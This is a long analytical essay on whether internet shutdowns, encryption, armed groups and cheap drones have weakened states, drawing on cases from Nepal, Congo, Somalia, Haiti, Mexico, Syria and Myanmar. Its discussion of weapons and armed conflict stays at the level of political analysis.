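A government's bluntest response is to turn the network off. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, the most it had recorded. Since governments usually do this when they are already in trouble, the number of protests that survive a shutdown is weak evidence of whether shutdowns work. Three recent cases ended very differently.

In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with the government. Young people, already angry about corruption, marched on 8 September, and police killed 19 of them. The government lifted the ban that night and the prime minister resigned the next day. Thousands of people then debated on Discord, a chat service, who should lead an interim government. The former chief justice they favoured took office within the week, after the army had negotiated with them.

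Tanzania cut off the internet on election day the following month, while security forces shot at protesters. The president began a new term with an official 98% of the vote. Iran imposed a near-total blackout in January 2026 during protests across the country. Outsiders needed weeks to begin to establish how many people its security forces had killed, and the authorities themselves acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths. Iran's conduct resembles the pattern Gohdes found in Syria, where blackouts coincided with indiscriminate killing.

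Nepal's block provoked the crowds it was meant to quieten, and Egypt's may have done the same. But in all three countries, the outcome seems to have depended more on whether the armed forces were willing to keep shooting than on who controlled the network. Phones can bring out large crowds but have much less influence on how soldiers respond to them.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments once treated strong encryption as a military technology, but it is now on almost every phone. Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official, considers it a clear case of a technology that the state tried and failed to hold back.

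Taylor's example is the phone of Syed Farook, who with his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection, and Apple refused, arguing that the same software could open other phones. On Hidden Forces, he recalled that Washington was split about evenly over whether companies should have to build in a "back door" for the authorities. Congress never decided, and in his account it could not have enforced a ban anyway, because people would have bought encrypted products from abroad and power had passed to "a networked level that the state could not stop".

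He left out how the case ended. In March 2016 the FBI paid an outside firm to break into the phone, got the data, and dropped the lawsuit without winning its argument for back doors.

Police have repeated this on a larger scale. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators got inside EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and by 2023 European authorities had attributed more than 6,500 arrests to the operation. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone service, ANOM, which led to over 800 arrests in 2021. Governments can also buy spyware, such as the Israeli product Pegasus, which reads messages on the phone itself, where they are no longer encrypted. Several governments have used Pegasus against journalists and opposition figures.

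Opinion in Washington has moved against back doors, though not as far as Taylor suggests when he says that nobody there still argues for them. In late 2024, after hackers whom American officials linked to China had got deep into American phone companies, federal officials advised people to use encrypted messaging. But the FBI was still asking for "responsibly managed" encryption, meaning encryption that companies could unlock under a court order.

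Other governments have kept seeking access to encrypted data. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers secretly order a company to maintain a means of access to users' data. In early 2025 the press reported that Britain had used the act to demand access to Apple's most strongly encrypted cloud storage, for which Apple holds no key. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers rather than weaken it. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October the press had reported a new order, limited to British users' data.

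In 2024, a group of senior EU officials made 42 recommendations on police access to data. Barez and colleagues read them as a call to revive mass retention of communications records and create back doors, and note that the public first saw them through a leak. Resistance has been strong, and in November 2025, after more than three years of dispute, the member governments dropped compulsory scanning of private messages for child abuse images from their negotiating position.

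Taylor's argument about buying from abroad holds for determined people, because programmers have published good encryption software and no law can withdraw it. But most people use whatever comes with their phone, and Apple and Google control the software on nearly all phones. This resembles Orwell's point about supply, since a government that can pressure two companies can affect almost everybody. Apple has stored its Chinese customers' cloud data, and the keys, inside China since 2018, and in 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese app store on the government's orders. Russia restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025 and then required sellers to install a state-backed messaging app on new phones. Russians can still make encrypted calls if both people go to the trouble of getting around these restrictions.

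## What happens where private armed groups outgun the state?

When Tanzania and Iran shut down the internet, phone companies and soldiers obeyed the government's orders. In Somalia, eastern Congo and Haiti, however, governments have for years lacked the men to enforce orders in some of their main towns. It is far from obvious that the spread of weapons brought these states down, although writers who expect force to disperse often cite such places as a preview, and Taylor's feudal future of warlords and militias closely resembles them.

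### Weak, paper and absent states

People usually call a state failed when its government can no longer do the basic work of a state across much of its territory, even though other countries still treat it as the government. *Statehood Without Capacity* (Spruk, 2026) divides that work into four abilities: centralising control of force, raising and spending taxes, administering policy across the territory, and upholding laws that people expect to last. Each ability supports the others. For example, taxes pay the police, who enforce court rulings.

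Spruk also explains why a weak state can stay weak. In his model, two rival factions form a unified government only if both agree, and either can refuse and keep its own gunmen and revenue. Foreign aid and diplomatic recognition may continue either way, so a faction loses little by refusing. He mainly has Palestine in mind, but Somalia shows an equally sharp gap between recognition and capacity. After 1991 it kept its seat at the United Nations without a working government. Somaliland, its northern region, declared independence, collected taxes and held elections, but no UN member recognised it until Israel did in December 2025.

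In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson classify states by their strength relative to society, borrowing Hobbes's term "Leviathan" for the state. A despotic Leviathan, such as China's, is strong, and its society is too weak to restrain it. An absent Leviathan barely exists, so people live either with constant violence or under a "cage of norms", customs strict enough to prevent it. A "paper Leviathan" has ministries and a constitution but can enforce very little. A shackled Leviathan is strong, but an organised society holds it to account. They argue that liberty lasts only in a narrow corridor between despotism and absence, where state and society each grow stronger in response to the other.

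In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, citizens and the state can gain power together. But they measure society's power by what people can do collectively, through parties, unions or village councils, so widespread rifle ownership adds to it only if the owners act together.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) had AI models score the power of the state and of society from 0 to 10 in twelve countries, decade by decade up to 2020. One model gave the Democratic Republic of the Congo about 3.2 on each, and gave the Somali state 2.6 and Somali society 4.6. These scores are only a rough guide. The models had probably learned from the expert ratings used to check them, and even so, changes in their scores for state power bore almost no relation to changes in an expert index of territorial control. Songhori classes both countries as absent Leviathans, but Congo has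 a president, a constitution and an army, so it arguably fits better among the paper Leviathans, as does Haiti, which the study leaves out.

### Did the guns or the weakness come first?

The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin studied civil wars in 161 countries between 1945 and 1999 in "Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War" (2003). They found that poverty predicted where wars began, while ethnic and religious diversity did not once they allowed for income. A country with income per head $1,000 lower had about 41% higher odds of a war starting in a given year. Mountains, large populations and recent independence also raised the risk.

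Fearon and Laitin interpreted income mainly as a sign of state capacity. Poor governments have badly paid police, few roads into the countryside and little idea of who lives there. Guerrilla groups often begin as a few hundred men with rifles, who survive only where the government can't find them. On this view, the rifles matter less than the weak police and the lack of roads.

Later studies have cast doubt on this interpretation. When Simeon Djankov and Marta Reynal-Querol (2010) compared each country with itself over time, the link between poverty and civil war disappeared. They concluded that older historical conditions produce both. Cameron Thies (2010) allowed for causation in both directions and found that civil war reduced a government's ability to tax, while that ability had no clear effect on whether war broke out. In a later paper for the World Bank, Fearon found that countries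 with worse governance than their income would predict were more likely to have a civil war over the next five to ten years. The low governance ratings came before the wars, but the experts who assign them may mark a country down because they already see signs of trouble.

None of these studies measured the supply of weapons. The Small Arms Survey's rifle prices come closer, but they do not distinguish the effect of cheap guns from that of weak borders. Cases where weapons arrived suddenly are more informative. In early 1997, after fraudulent investment schemes wiped out many Albanians' savings, crowds took more than 500,000 weapons from army depots within weeks. The government lost control of the south, and about 2,000 people died. An Italian-led force arrived in April, voters elected a new government that summer, and the state gradually recovered, although most of the guns were still in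 private hands.

After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Tuareg fighters who had served him took heavy weapons from Libya home to Mali, and within months rebels controlled the north of the country. Fighters also returned to Niger, but its army disarmed many of them at the border and no similar rebellion followed. The weapons plausibly pushed Mali into collapse, which suggests that an influx of arms can break a state, more easily if the state is already weak.

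The governments of Somalia and Haiti helped arm the groups that later defied them. The Somali dictator Siad Barre got arms from the Soviet Union and then the United States, and clan militias looted his arsenals as he fell in January 1991. Haiti dissolved its army in 1995, and politicians and businessmen paid gangs to deliver votes and break up protests. The gangs' guns come mostly from the United States and would be much harder to bring in if Haiti controlled its ports.

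### Somalia without a government

In "Better Off Stateless" (2007), the economist Peter Leeson found that 14 of 18 measures of welfare in Somalia were better in 2000–2005, after the state had collapsed, than in the last years of Barre's rule. Infant deaths fell from 152 to 115 per 1,000 births, life expectancy rose by about two years, and many more people had phones. Literacy and school enrolment fell. Leeson argued that Barre's government had seized property and bombed its own cities, so its collapse removed more harm than good. He claimed only that having no government can be better than having a very bad one.

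His dates favour his argument because they leave out 1991 and 1992, when famine and fighting killed more than 200,000 people, and because his earlier period includes Barre's war against the north. Most of his figures are international agencies' estimates for a country that had no working statistical office. Phones and vaccines were spreading across most of Africa, so Somalia has to be compared with its neighbours. Benjamin Powell and two co-authors did this in 2008 and found that Somalia had improved relative to them on several measures, but their data had the same weaknesses. The national averages may also include Somaliland, which had a government.

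Leeson's second period ended before Somalia's famine of 2010–2012, which killed about 260,000 people. The same drought hit Kenya and Ethiopia, but neither had a famine on that scale. Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group that had expelled many aid agencies, controlled some of the worst-affected areas. This is strong evidence that the earlier improvements were not secure.

Somalis still had a form of governance when they were stateless, which the political scientist Ken Menkhaus called "governance without government". Clan elders settled disputes, and clan members jointly paid compensation when one of them killed someone. A person's safety therefore depended on the strength of his clan, and minorities without a strong militia suffered badly. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, this is a cage of norms, and it protected people as members of groups.

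Around 1999, leading businessmen in Mogadishu stopped paying the warlords, hired away their militiamen, and put them under the control of Islamic courts. The courts captured the whole city in 2006. Ethiopia then invaded and drove them out, and al-Shabaab, which began as the courts' youth militia, took over much of the south. Somalia has had an internationally recognised federal government since 2012, protected by foreign troops. The Hiraal Institute, a research group in Mogadishu, estimated in 2020 that al-Shabaab was collecting at least $15 million a month, more than half of it in the capital, which the government nominally controlled.

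### Roving and stationary bandits

In "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development" (1993), the economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation for why armed men start to govern. In his account, a roving bandit takes everything he can carry and moves on, and his victims have little reason to plant or save because the next bandit will take that too. A bandit strong enough to keep the others out does better by staying and taking only a regular share, so that people keep producing. Olson's example of this "stationary bandit" was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed heavily but suppressed other thieves, and whose subjects apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

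Suppose a village owns animals and tools worth 100, and an armed group can either seize them all once or collect 25 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, the group gains more from taxing if it expects to stay for more than four years, and more from seizing everything if it expects to lose the village sooner. If it takes half of everything people earn, it gains 50 cents from each extra dollar they produce, so it profits from spending a dollar on protecting them whenever this raises their output by more than two dollars. Self-interest can therefore lead an armed group to provide some of the protection Hobbes expected from a social contract, though people never agreed to the arrangement and the ruler keeps much of the gain.

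The sociologist Charles Tilly took a less generous view in a 1985 essay, comparing early European states to protection rackets, in which the protector is often the source of the danger. Both accounts were hard to test because states normally form before anyone collects statistics.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

A test was possible in eastern Congo, where the central government has lost direct control of much of the territory since the wars of the 1990s to rebels, village militias, foreign-backed groups and units of its own army. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) reconstructs the history of 239 villages and their 411 mines for each year from 1995 to 2013. A team of ten surveyors spent a week in each village. They interviewed households, trained local people who knew the village's history to write it down,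 and compared the two accounts.

The study compares coltan and gold. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner may dig about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms. A gold miner produces between 0.1 and 10 grams a day, and miners hide the gold, sometimes by swallowing it.

In 2000, demand for electronics, including a new Sony games console, set off speculation in coltan. Its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram and collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors sought a safe investment. Congolese militias did not cause either change, so Sánchez de la Sierra could use American prices to test how armed groups react when a place becomes more valuable. He compared coltan and gold areas with other areas in the same years.

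Armed groups first reacted to the coltan boom with violence. The share of coltan areas they attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, against 25 points in gold areas. Then groups settled at the coltan mines, where they drove out rivals, guarded the miners, and taxed each load at a roadblock on the path out. The estimates imply that each doubling of the price raised the chance of a single group controlling a coltan mine by about five percentage points. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, since traders flew coltan out, and it outlasted the boom by three to six years. Sánchez de la Sierra found that stockpiling by local traders, which kept the price up for a while, could not explain why the groups' control lasted.

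Roadblocks are almost useless for taxing gold. When the gold price rose, armed groups mostly settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the money, rather than taking over the mines to the extent they did with coltan. Each doubling of the price raised the chance that a group would settle in such a village by about eight percentage points. The groups sold permits to work at the mine and taxed food markets. This required records and staff, so groups in gold areas also became more likely to run tax offices and courts. In coltan villages, groups dismantled such offices when the price rose, because roadblocks brought in money with less work. Sánchez de la Sierra compares this to England, which could rely on customs duties at its ports, and France, which had to build an administration to tax people inland.

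In eastern Congo, because people could hide their earnings, rulers began counting and licensing people instead of counting sacks. Being able to hide earnings may therefore protect individuals less than it seems to.

The Congolese militia NDC-R took on many of the functions of a state. In September 2017 it had 2,377 fighters and administrators, 2,028 Kalashnikov-type rifles and 1,180 spears, and it controlled 108 villages. It taxed 38,480 adults monthly, using a census to collect the tax and giving out tokens as receipts, much as the Belgian colonial government had. It taxed business turnover at 10%, a rate set to compete with the Congolese state's. It held a monopoly on selling beer and cigarettes, punished theft and tax evasion, and had its own anthem.

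### Who gained from the bandits

Sánchez de la Sierra recorded 615 episodes in which a single armed group ruled a village. The rulers differed widely.

| Ruler of the village | Share of episodes | Households calling it legitimate | Years in which it protected the village | Years in which it ran courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups from outside the area, often foreign-linked | 37% | 17% | 29% | 70% |
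| Congolese army units acting for themselves | 26% | 69% | 72% | 28% |
| Regional militias | 19% | 20% | 28% | 69% |
| Village militias | 18% | 75% | 59% | 49% |

The legitimacy figures come only from North Kivu, the last province the team surveyed. They complicate Weber's definition of the state, because villagers often accepted the authority of soldiers who taxed them illegally.

To measure welfare, he combined cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive there) and people moving into the village. Villages did better under a militia or an army unit than under no ruler, but did no better under an outside group. Richer villages may attract armed rulers, so he also used the 2003 peace deal, after which many groups withdrew. By this test, militia rule raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect.

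He attributes the difference to motive, since militias arise from the local population and care more about it. But the gains come mainly from the regional militias, which seldom protected villages and which only a fifth of households considered legitimate. The data suggest a simpler explanation, that villages under militias escaped much of the war and the others caught up after 2003. The gain was therefore relative to being attacked, often by groups of the same kind. The data also rely on people's memories of events up to two decades old, and the coltan result depends heavily on one year's price spike, though it held up in most of his checks.

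A follow-up, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, tested Olson's point about time. By 2009, armed groups were taxing and administering many remote villages. The paper found that after a military operation made regular taxation impossible for them, the same rebels turned to plundering the people they had taxed. This did not happen when the government negotiated with rebels instead, but negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy. If an army can drive rebels out but cannot govern in their place, villagers may end up worse off.

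Since then, Congo has lost more ground to an organised army than to dispersed gunmen. In early 2025 the rebel group M23, which UN experts say Rwandan troops support, captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities of the Kivu provinces, and appointed its own governors. The experts had earlier estimated that M23 was making about $800,000 a month by taxing coltan from the mines at Rubaya.

### Haiti in 2026

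In 2024 Haiti's main gangs joined forces as Viv Ansanm ("Living Together") and forced the prime minister to resign. In March 2026 they controlled an estimated 85% of the capital, Port-au-Prince, according to bne IntelliNews' *Haiti violence kills over 5,500 in ten months, UN says* (2026). By May nearly 1.47 million people, about one Haitian in eight, had fled their homes, according to UN News' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026).

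The UN human rights office counted 4,595 people killed in Haiti between January and October, according to Arab News's *UN urges forces in Haiti to use deadly force only as last resort* (2026). UN figures in EFE's *Un pandillero muere en operación de la Fuerza de Supresión de bandas* (2026) attribute 50% of the deaths between July and September to security operations against gangs, 45% to gangs and 5% to self-defence groups. The security forces' share was higher between March 2025 and January 2026, when security operations killed 3,497 people and gangs killed 1,424, according to OHCHR's *Haiti UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach* (2026). The UN estimates that security operations killed more than 300 bystanders in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Haiti police operation kills 34 suspected gang members in capital* (2026).

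Both of Olson's kinds of bandit are visible in Haiti. Since 2021 gangs have charged tolls on the main road south from the capital, and in Cité Soleil, a poor district, a gang leader has drawn up a list of candidates for local office. *ONU documenta 4,595 muertos por violencia de bandas en Haití* (Diario Libre, 2026) reports that two residents who denounced the list were shot dead. The leader evidently plans to stay, since the list is an attempt to choose the mayor in elections due in 2027.

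But *Haiti* (2026), by BINUH, the UN's office in the country, describes gangs attacking farmers in their fields in the Artibonite valley, though a ruler hoping to tax the harvest would have reason not to. Between April and June, rival gangs fought over territory and revenue in Cité Soleil and a nearby plain, killing 463 people and driving out more than 18,000. They raped women and burned homes to expel people who lived under a rival. As in Congo in 2000, gangs still fighting over a place treat its people much worse than Olson's settled ruler would.

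Outside forces have not yet changed this. In September 2025 the Security Council authorised a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550 people to replace a Kenyan-led mission of up to 2,500, according to The Rio Times' *Haiti Police Say 20 More Gang Members Killed* (2026). The new force was still not fully deployed in August 2026. El Salvador sent more than 2,000 soldiers in late October 2026, after four of its airmen disappeared in an ambush, and said it would withdraw them once it had rescued the men. Haiti's government and a private company run by Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater, have also formed a task force that attacks gangs with explosive drones. Police claimed to have killed at least 54 suspected gang members on 19 and 20 November in Martissant, the district that controls the road south, but no independent body has confirmed the figure.

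Some signs suggest that the state is recovering. BINUH reported in January that gangs failed to expand within the capital in late 2025, largely because of police operations. Deaths rose to 1,642 in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to 1,408 in the second and 1,167 in the third. Yet the UN human rights spokeswoman said in November that the gangs had gained members since foreign soldiers arrived, and that security had worsened. About half of the members are minors, many with no other way to survive. She also listed new tactics, including organised kidnapping and reprisals against people suspected of helping the police. Rebels in Congo attacked villagers when they lost tax revenue, and gangs that fear losing their territory may be doing the same, though nobody has tested this for Haiti. Analysts quoted in reports of the Martissant operation warned that strikes without a plan to hold the ground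 could end up harming residents.

### If one person could destroy a town

Rifles are common in all three countries, but few individuals have become powerful by owning one. A man with a rifle can rob a miner on a path, but to guard the path day and night he needs companions, and they need pay. Paying them regularly means taxing someone, which soon requires rules about who owes what. The NDC-R had about one fighter or administrator for every sixteen adults it taxed, and those adults could not vote it out. Most people with guns in such places either joined a group or paid one.

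Researchers counted 132 armed groups in eastern Congo in 2017, which fits Hirshleifer's view that many armed parties can coexist when extra fighting brings little extra gain. Forests, bad roads and foreign backers all make a decisive victory difficult there. Taylor's feudal outcome fairly describes these small hierarchies, but they count against his hope that voluntary networks of citizens will take over when the state fails. Somaliland comes closest to that hope, but even there the clans had to build a central administration and demobilise their militias.

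If one person with a single weapon could kill thousands, force would no longer depend on organisation. If each of the 38,480 adults under the NDC-R had a one in 10,000 chance of carrying out such an attack in a given year, the group would face nearly four attacks a year, and riflemen at roadblocks could not stop them. It could not honestly promise protection, so villagers would have less reason to pay. Its leaders would also have less reason to think about the future, and on Olson's argument they would start to plunder. They might instead try to watch everyone, or hold families responsible for what their members do, as Japan's shogunate held the lords' families hostage.

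This is only an inference, since no society has had such weapons in many private hands. Suicide bombing is a partial comparison, and its attackers still depend on organisations. Al-Shabaab's bombers have killed ministers, but the group trains them, builds the bombs and chooses the targets.

Collapsed states also seem poor places to develop such weapons. The cult that released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995 built its chemical plant in Japan, where it had qualified chemists, reliable electricity and police who hesitated to investigate a religious group. Al-Qaeda tried to produce anthrax in Afghanistan before 2001 but apparently never made a usable weapon.

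War zones are better at teaching people to use existing weapons. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, estimate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying the rate of attempts, their chance of success and the severity of a successful attack. They judge that skills learned in war zones are likely to raise the chance of success but not the number of attempts. In their view, what has spread from these wars so far is human skill, such as how to avoid countermeasures, which people have mostly learned by fighting in groups.

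## Have cheap drones weakened states?

Cheap drones let armed groups attack from the air, which for most of the past century only governments could do. An air force needs runways, mechanics and pilots with years of training, and a single fighter jet costs tens of millions of dollars. Companies designed small drones for photographers and farmers, and kept prices down by using cameras, batteries and sensors that the mobile phone industry had already made cheap. Software does most of the flying, so a beginner can learn in days. Losing a drone costs some money but does not kill the operator.

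Mexico's Chamber of Deputies (2023) listed simple drones at under 700 pesos (about $40) and industrial ones at 100,000 pesos (about $6,000) or more. Shooting one down can cost far more. In 2017 the American general David Perkins said an ally had fired a Patriot missile, worth about $3 million, at a drone worth about $200. Even a Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile, costs several hundred thousand dollars. Ukraine has cut the cost by using small interceptor drones at a few thousand dollars each. Many armies also use jammers, which cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. Jammers can be reused, so the cost of stopping each drone falls with every attack.

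A Stinger missile that costs more than the drone it shoots down is still good value if it saves a helicopter. But a government has to pay for defences at every place it wants to protect, because an attacker needs only one undefended place.

### Cartels in Mexico

The most quoted count of drone attacks by armed groups comes from Mexico, where attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in part of 2023. Kempkey and colleagues cite a Washington research organisation for these figures, which originally came from Mexico's defence ministry. CBS News (2023) reported the 2023 figure that August and added that the true number might be higher, because residents of parts of Michoacán, a western state, described attacks as almost daily.

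Later figures are not comparable with this series. Particle News' *Mexico logs 16 armed drone strikes on army across five states* reports that the ministry recorded 16 attacks on army personnel with drones and improvised explosives in 2025, but that leaves out attacks on rivals, police and villagers. ACLED, a research organisation, compiles reports of political violence around the world. It attributed 42 attacks between 2021 and 2025 to the Jalisco cartel, about 19% of the total, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). That implies some 220 attacks in all, fewer than the ministry counted in 2022 alone. ACLED can count only attacks that somebody has reported publicly, and few reporters work in the villages that suffer most. Its count for another cartel, La Nueva Familia Michoacana, went from 6 in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and then 2 in 2025, which may reflect fewer attacks or fewer reports. The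 rise up to 2023 is well documented, but the trend since then is unclear.

The cartels have attacked harder targets. In August 2024 the army acknowledged for the first time that cartel drones had killed soldiers, according to the American public broadcaster KEDT (2026). In October 2025 three drones carrying explosives struck a state prosecutors' building in Tijuana. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones now and in the future* also describes criminal groups using drones to watch, intimidate and control local people.

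But the cartels were already strong in these places. The government first sent thousands of soldiers to Michoacán to fight them in 2006, long before anyone there had an armed drone. Drones have made these groups more dangerous, especially to villagers and to each other, but the state had failed to dislodge them even before they had drones.

### Mali and Syria

In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, governments got armed drones before their opponents did. In December 2022, Mali received Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, which cost millions of dollars each. In November 2023, its army and Russian mercenaries, with help from air strikes, retook Kidal, a northern town that Tuareg rebels had held for most of a decade. JNIM, the region's main jihadist coalition, began attacking with small commercial drones in 2023, and by late 2025 ACLED had recorded several dozen such attacks in Mali and Burkina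 Faso. But JNIM did some of its worst damage to Mali in the autumn of 2025 by burning the tankers that carried fuel to the capital, Bamako. Schools closed across the country for two weeks. The tanker attacks required only men with rifles and motorbikes, because the army was too thinly spread to guard the roads.

Syria is a stronger case for the view that drones weaken states, because the government fell. On 27 November 2024 rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group, attacked from the north-western province of Idlib. A specialised HTS drone unit struck the government's vehicles and commanders. The rebels held most of Aleppo within four days and entered Damascus on 8 December, while President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia.

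Drones probably helped to turn the army's retreat into a rout. But Assad's soldiers were paid very little, and many went home without fighting. Russia, his main protector, was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had just crippled his ally Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia. His own forces had attacked Idlib with small drones that year too. Above all, HTS was already a small state, having spent years in Idlib collecting taxes, running ministries and merging rival factions under one command. Its leader became Syria's president in January 2025 and began rebuilding a central government, much as Levine and Modica's model of fallen states would predict.

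### Myanmar's drone war

In Myanmar's civil war, both sides have used drones for years, and ACLED has recorded more drone events there than anywhere except Russia and Ukraine. The army seized power in February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters over the following months. Many young people then took up arms, either in new groups called People's Defence Forces or alongside ethnic armies that had fought the government near the borders for decades. The new groups had very few guns and little ammunition. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates their first reported drone attack to December 2021.

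Many of the early drone operators were students who had fled the cities and taught themselves from online videos. Their skill won the new groups the respect and cooperation of the larger ethnic armies, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). The political scientist Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, adds that videos of attacks posted on social media encouraged recruits and donors. In this early period, drones let small groups attack fortified posts they could not have stormed.

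On 27 October 2023, three ethnic armies began a joint offensive, Operation 1027, in Myanmar's north-east. They had bought drones in bulk from Chinese shops, and Arnold estimates they dropped more than 20,000 bombs. They took dozens of towns and the main crossings into China, and captured heavy weapons that they used in later attacks. Other groups followed their example, and the resistance seized nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of 2024. By late 2024, the BBC estimated that the army had stable control of only 21% of the country. An officer told AFP, in a report carried by SpaceWar, that the army had "lost some military posts in the regions because of bombing by drones".

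The army then copied its enemies. It bought between 2,000 and 3,000 agricultural drones from China in mid-2024, set up a drone directorate that July, and began making drones that closely resembled the resistance's. It also put stronger jammers in almost all its major bases. In September 2024 it asked China to keep drones and parts from reaching the resistance, and China began restricting exports two months later. The price resistance groups paid for an agricultural drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250 by 2025, though inflation and a falling currency also pushed it up.

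In Myanmar, ACLED counted more than 130 drone strikes by the resistance in January 2024 and five or six by the army. By February 2025 the army was ahead, with nearly 50 strikes against fewer than 40 by the resistance. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026), which uses a separate count, attributed 13 of the 15 strikes in a fortnight of February 2026 to the army. Su Mon Thant, who wrote ACLED's report, told DW that the army could order a thousand drones from China while a resistance group struggled to get two in three months.

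### How much of the shift drones explain

The army began to recover ground at about the time it overtook the resistance in drones. But the resistance took most of its towns in early 2024, when its drone strikes were already falling sharply, according to DW. China's export limits came too late to have started the fall. ACLED's counting method may explain some of the mismatch, because it does not count a drone strike separately if it happens during a ground battle. If operators moved from isolated raids to supporting sieges, their strikes would have dropped out of the count as they became more important.

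Aircraft did more of the army's bombing than drones. The army carried out 197 airstrikes between January and May 2023, 640 in the same months of 2024 and 1,134 in 2025. DVB's *Changing Conflict Dynamics in Myanmar* (2026), which uses ACLED's data up to June 2026, shows that airstrikes peaked in 2025 while ground clashes levelled off, and that planes and helicopters remained the main means of attack. Drones also contributed to the airstrikes. An ACLED analyst quoted in The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, 'human waves'* (2025) said that reconnaissance drones increasingly guided them.

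Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta's Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* (2026) counted 3,163 airstrikes in 177 townships up to May 2026. Of these, 639 hit 15 townships that the army later retook, an average of about 43 each, compared with about 16 in each of the other townships. The army probably bombed hardest where it already planned to attack, so the difference does not prove that the airstrikes were why it retook the towns.

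The army also needed more soldiers and less fighting near the Chinese border. It began conscription in February 2024 and sent at least 70,000 conscripts into its 2025 offensives. China, which has pipelines and mines in Myanmar and feared the government's collapse, pressed the ethnic armies to stop fighting. One of the three groups that launched Operation 1027 signed a ceasefire in January 2025 and handed back the city of Lashio that spring. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar's military capitalizes on foreign support* dates the army's momentum from the ceasefires with that group. According to Myanmar Peace Monitor, the towns that the resistance lost in fighting, rather than gave up in negotiations, fell mostly because it lacked the men and ammunition to withstand combined air and ground attacks.

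Nobody has separated these causes statistically. Most likely, drones mattered a great deal when the resistance was overrunning fortified bases, but less in the army's recovery, which was mainly due to jets, conscripts and Chinese pressure.

That recovery is also smaller than the drone figures suggest. By the end of June 2026 the army had retaken 22 of the 101 towns it had lost since the coup, three of them through Chinese mediation, according to ISP-Myanmar's *MAF's Offensives Expand into FDI Territories* (2026). Those gains amounted to about 9% of the land it had lost. Other monitors' counts of recaptured towns range from 17 to 27, partly because they end on different dates. ISP-Myanmar's *Regime Loses Control of an Estimated 38 Percent of Territory* (2026) covers the situation at the end of 2025, and its *Resistance Forces' Control Areas Expanded After Operation 1027* (2026) puts the share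 outside the army's control at 39% in late May 2026. The two estimates may differ slightly in method, but they give no sign that the army was winning back the countryside.

The army still had the advantage in the war late in 2026. In November, state media announced the capture of a resistance regional headquarters and ten other bases in the south, though Business Standard's *Myanmar military captures key resistance headquarters, 10 opposition bases* notes that nobody could independently confirm the report. In its *Myanmar outlook* (2026), ACLED describes resistance groups returning to guerrilla warfare and considers a decisive victory for the army unlikely, partly because so many young people have left the country to escape conscription.

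### Did drones revolutionise war?

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, describe air warfare as a contest between attackers who try to hide and defenders who try to find them. They argue that the side that has mastered the tactics and technology of this contest wins. They examined the wars in Libya and Syria and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, all of which supporters of a "drone revolution" had cited. According to a summary in Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare*, they found that drones worked well for skilled, well-equipped forces fighting much weaker ones, became less effective against advanced air defences, and did not win wars without troops on the ground. Calcara, Gilli and Gilli (2021) had earlier concluded from the same wars that drones had not narrowed the gap between strong and weak.

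That argument was mostly about large drones. If it held for every kind, it would nearly settle whether drones empower armed groups. *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023), a later restatement, deals with armed drones such as the American Reaper and the Turkish TB2, nearly all of which governments own. A civilian quadcopter is a different weapon because it is small, hard to see on radar and cheap enough to lose.

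The war in Ukraine has supported the argument about large drones. Ukraine's TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion but became much less useful once Russia organised its air defences. A Ukrainian pilot quoted by Lawfare gave the Gray Eagle, a large American drone, a 90% chance of being shot down. The Houthis, an armed group that governs much of Yemen and receives missiles from Iran, shot down seven Reapers in roughly six weeks in the spring of 2025. Each was worth about $30 million.

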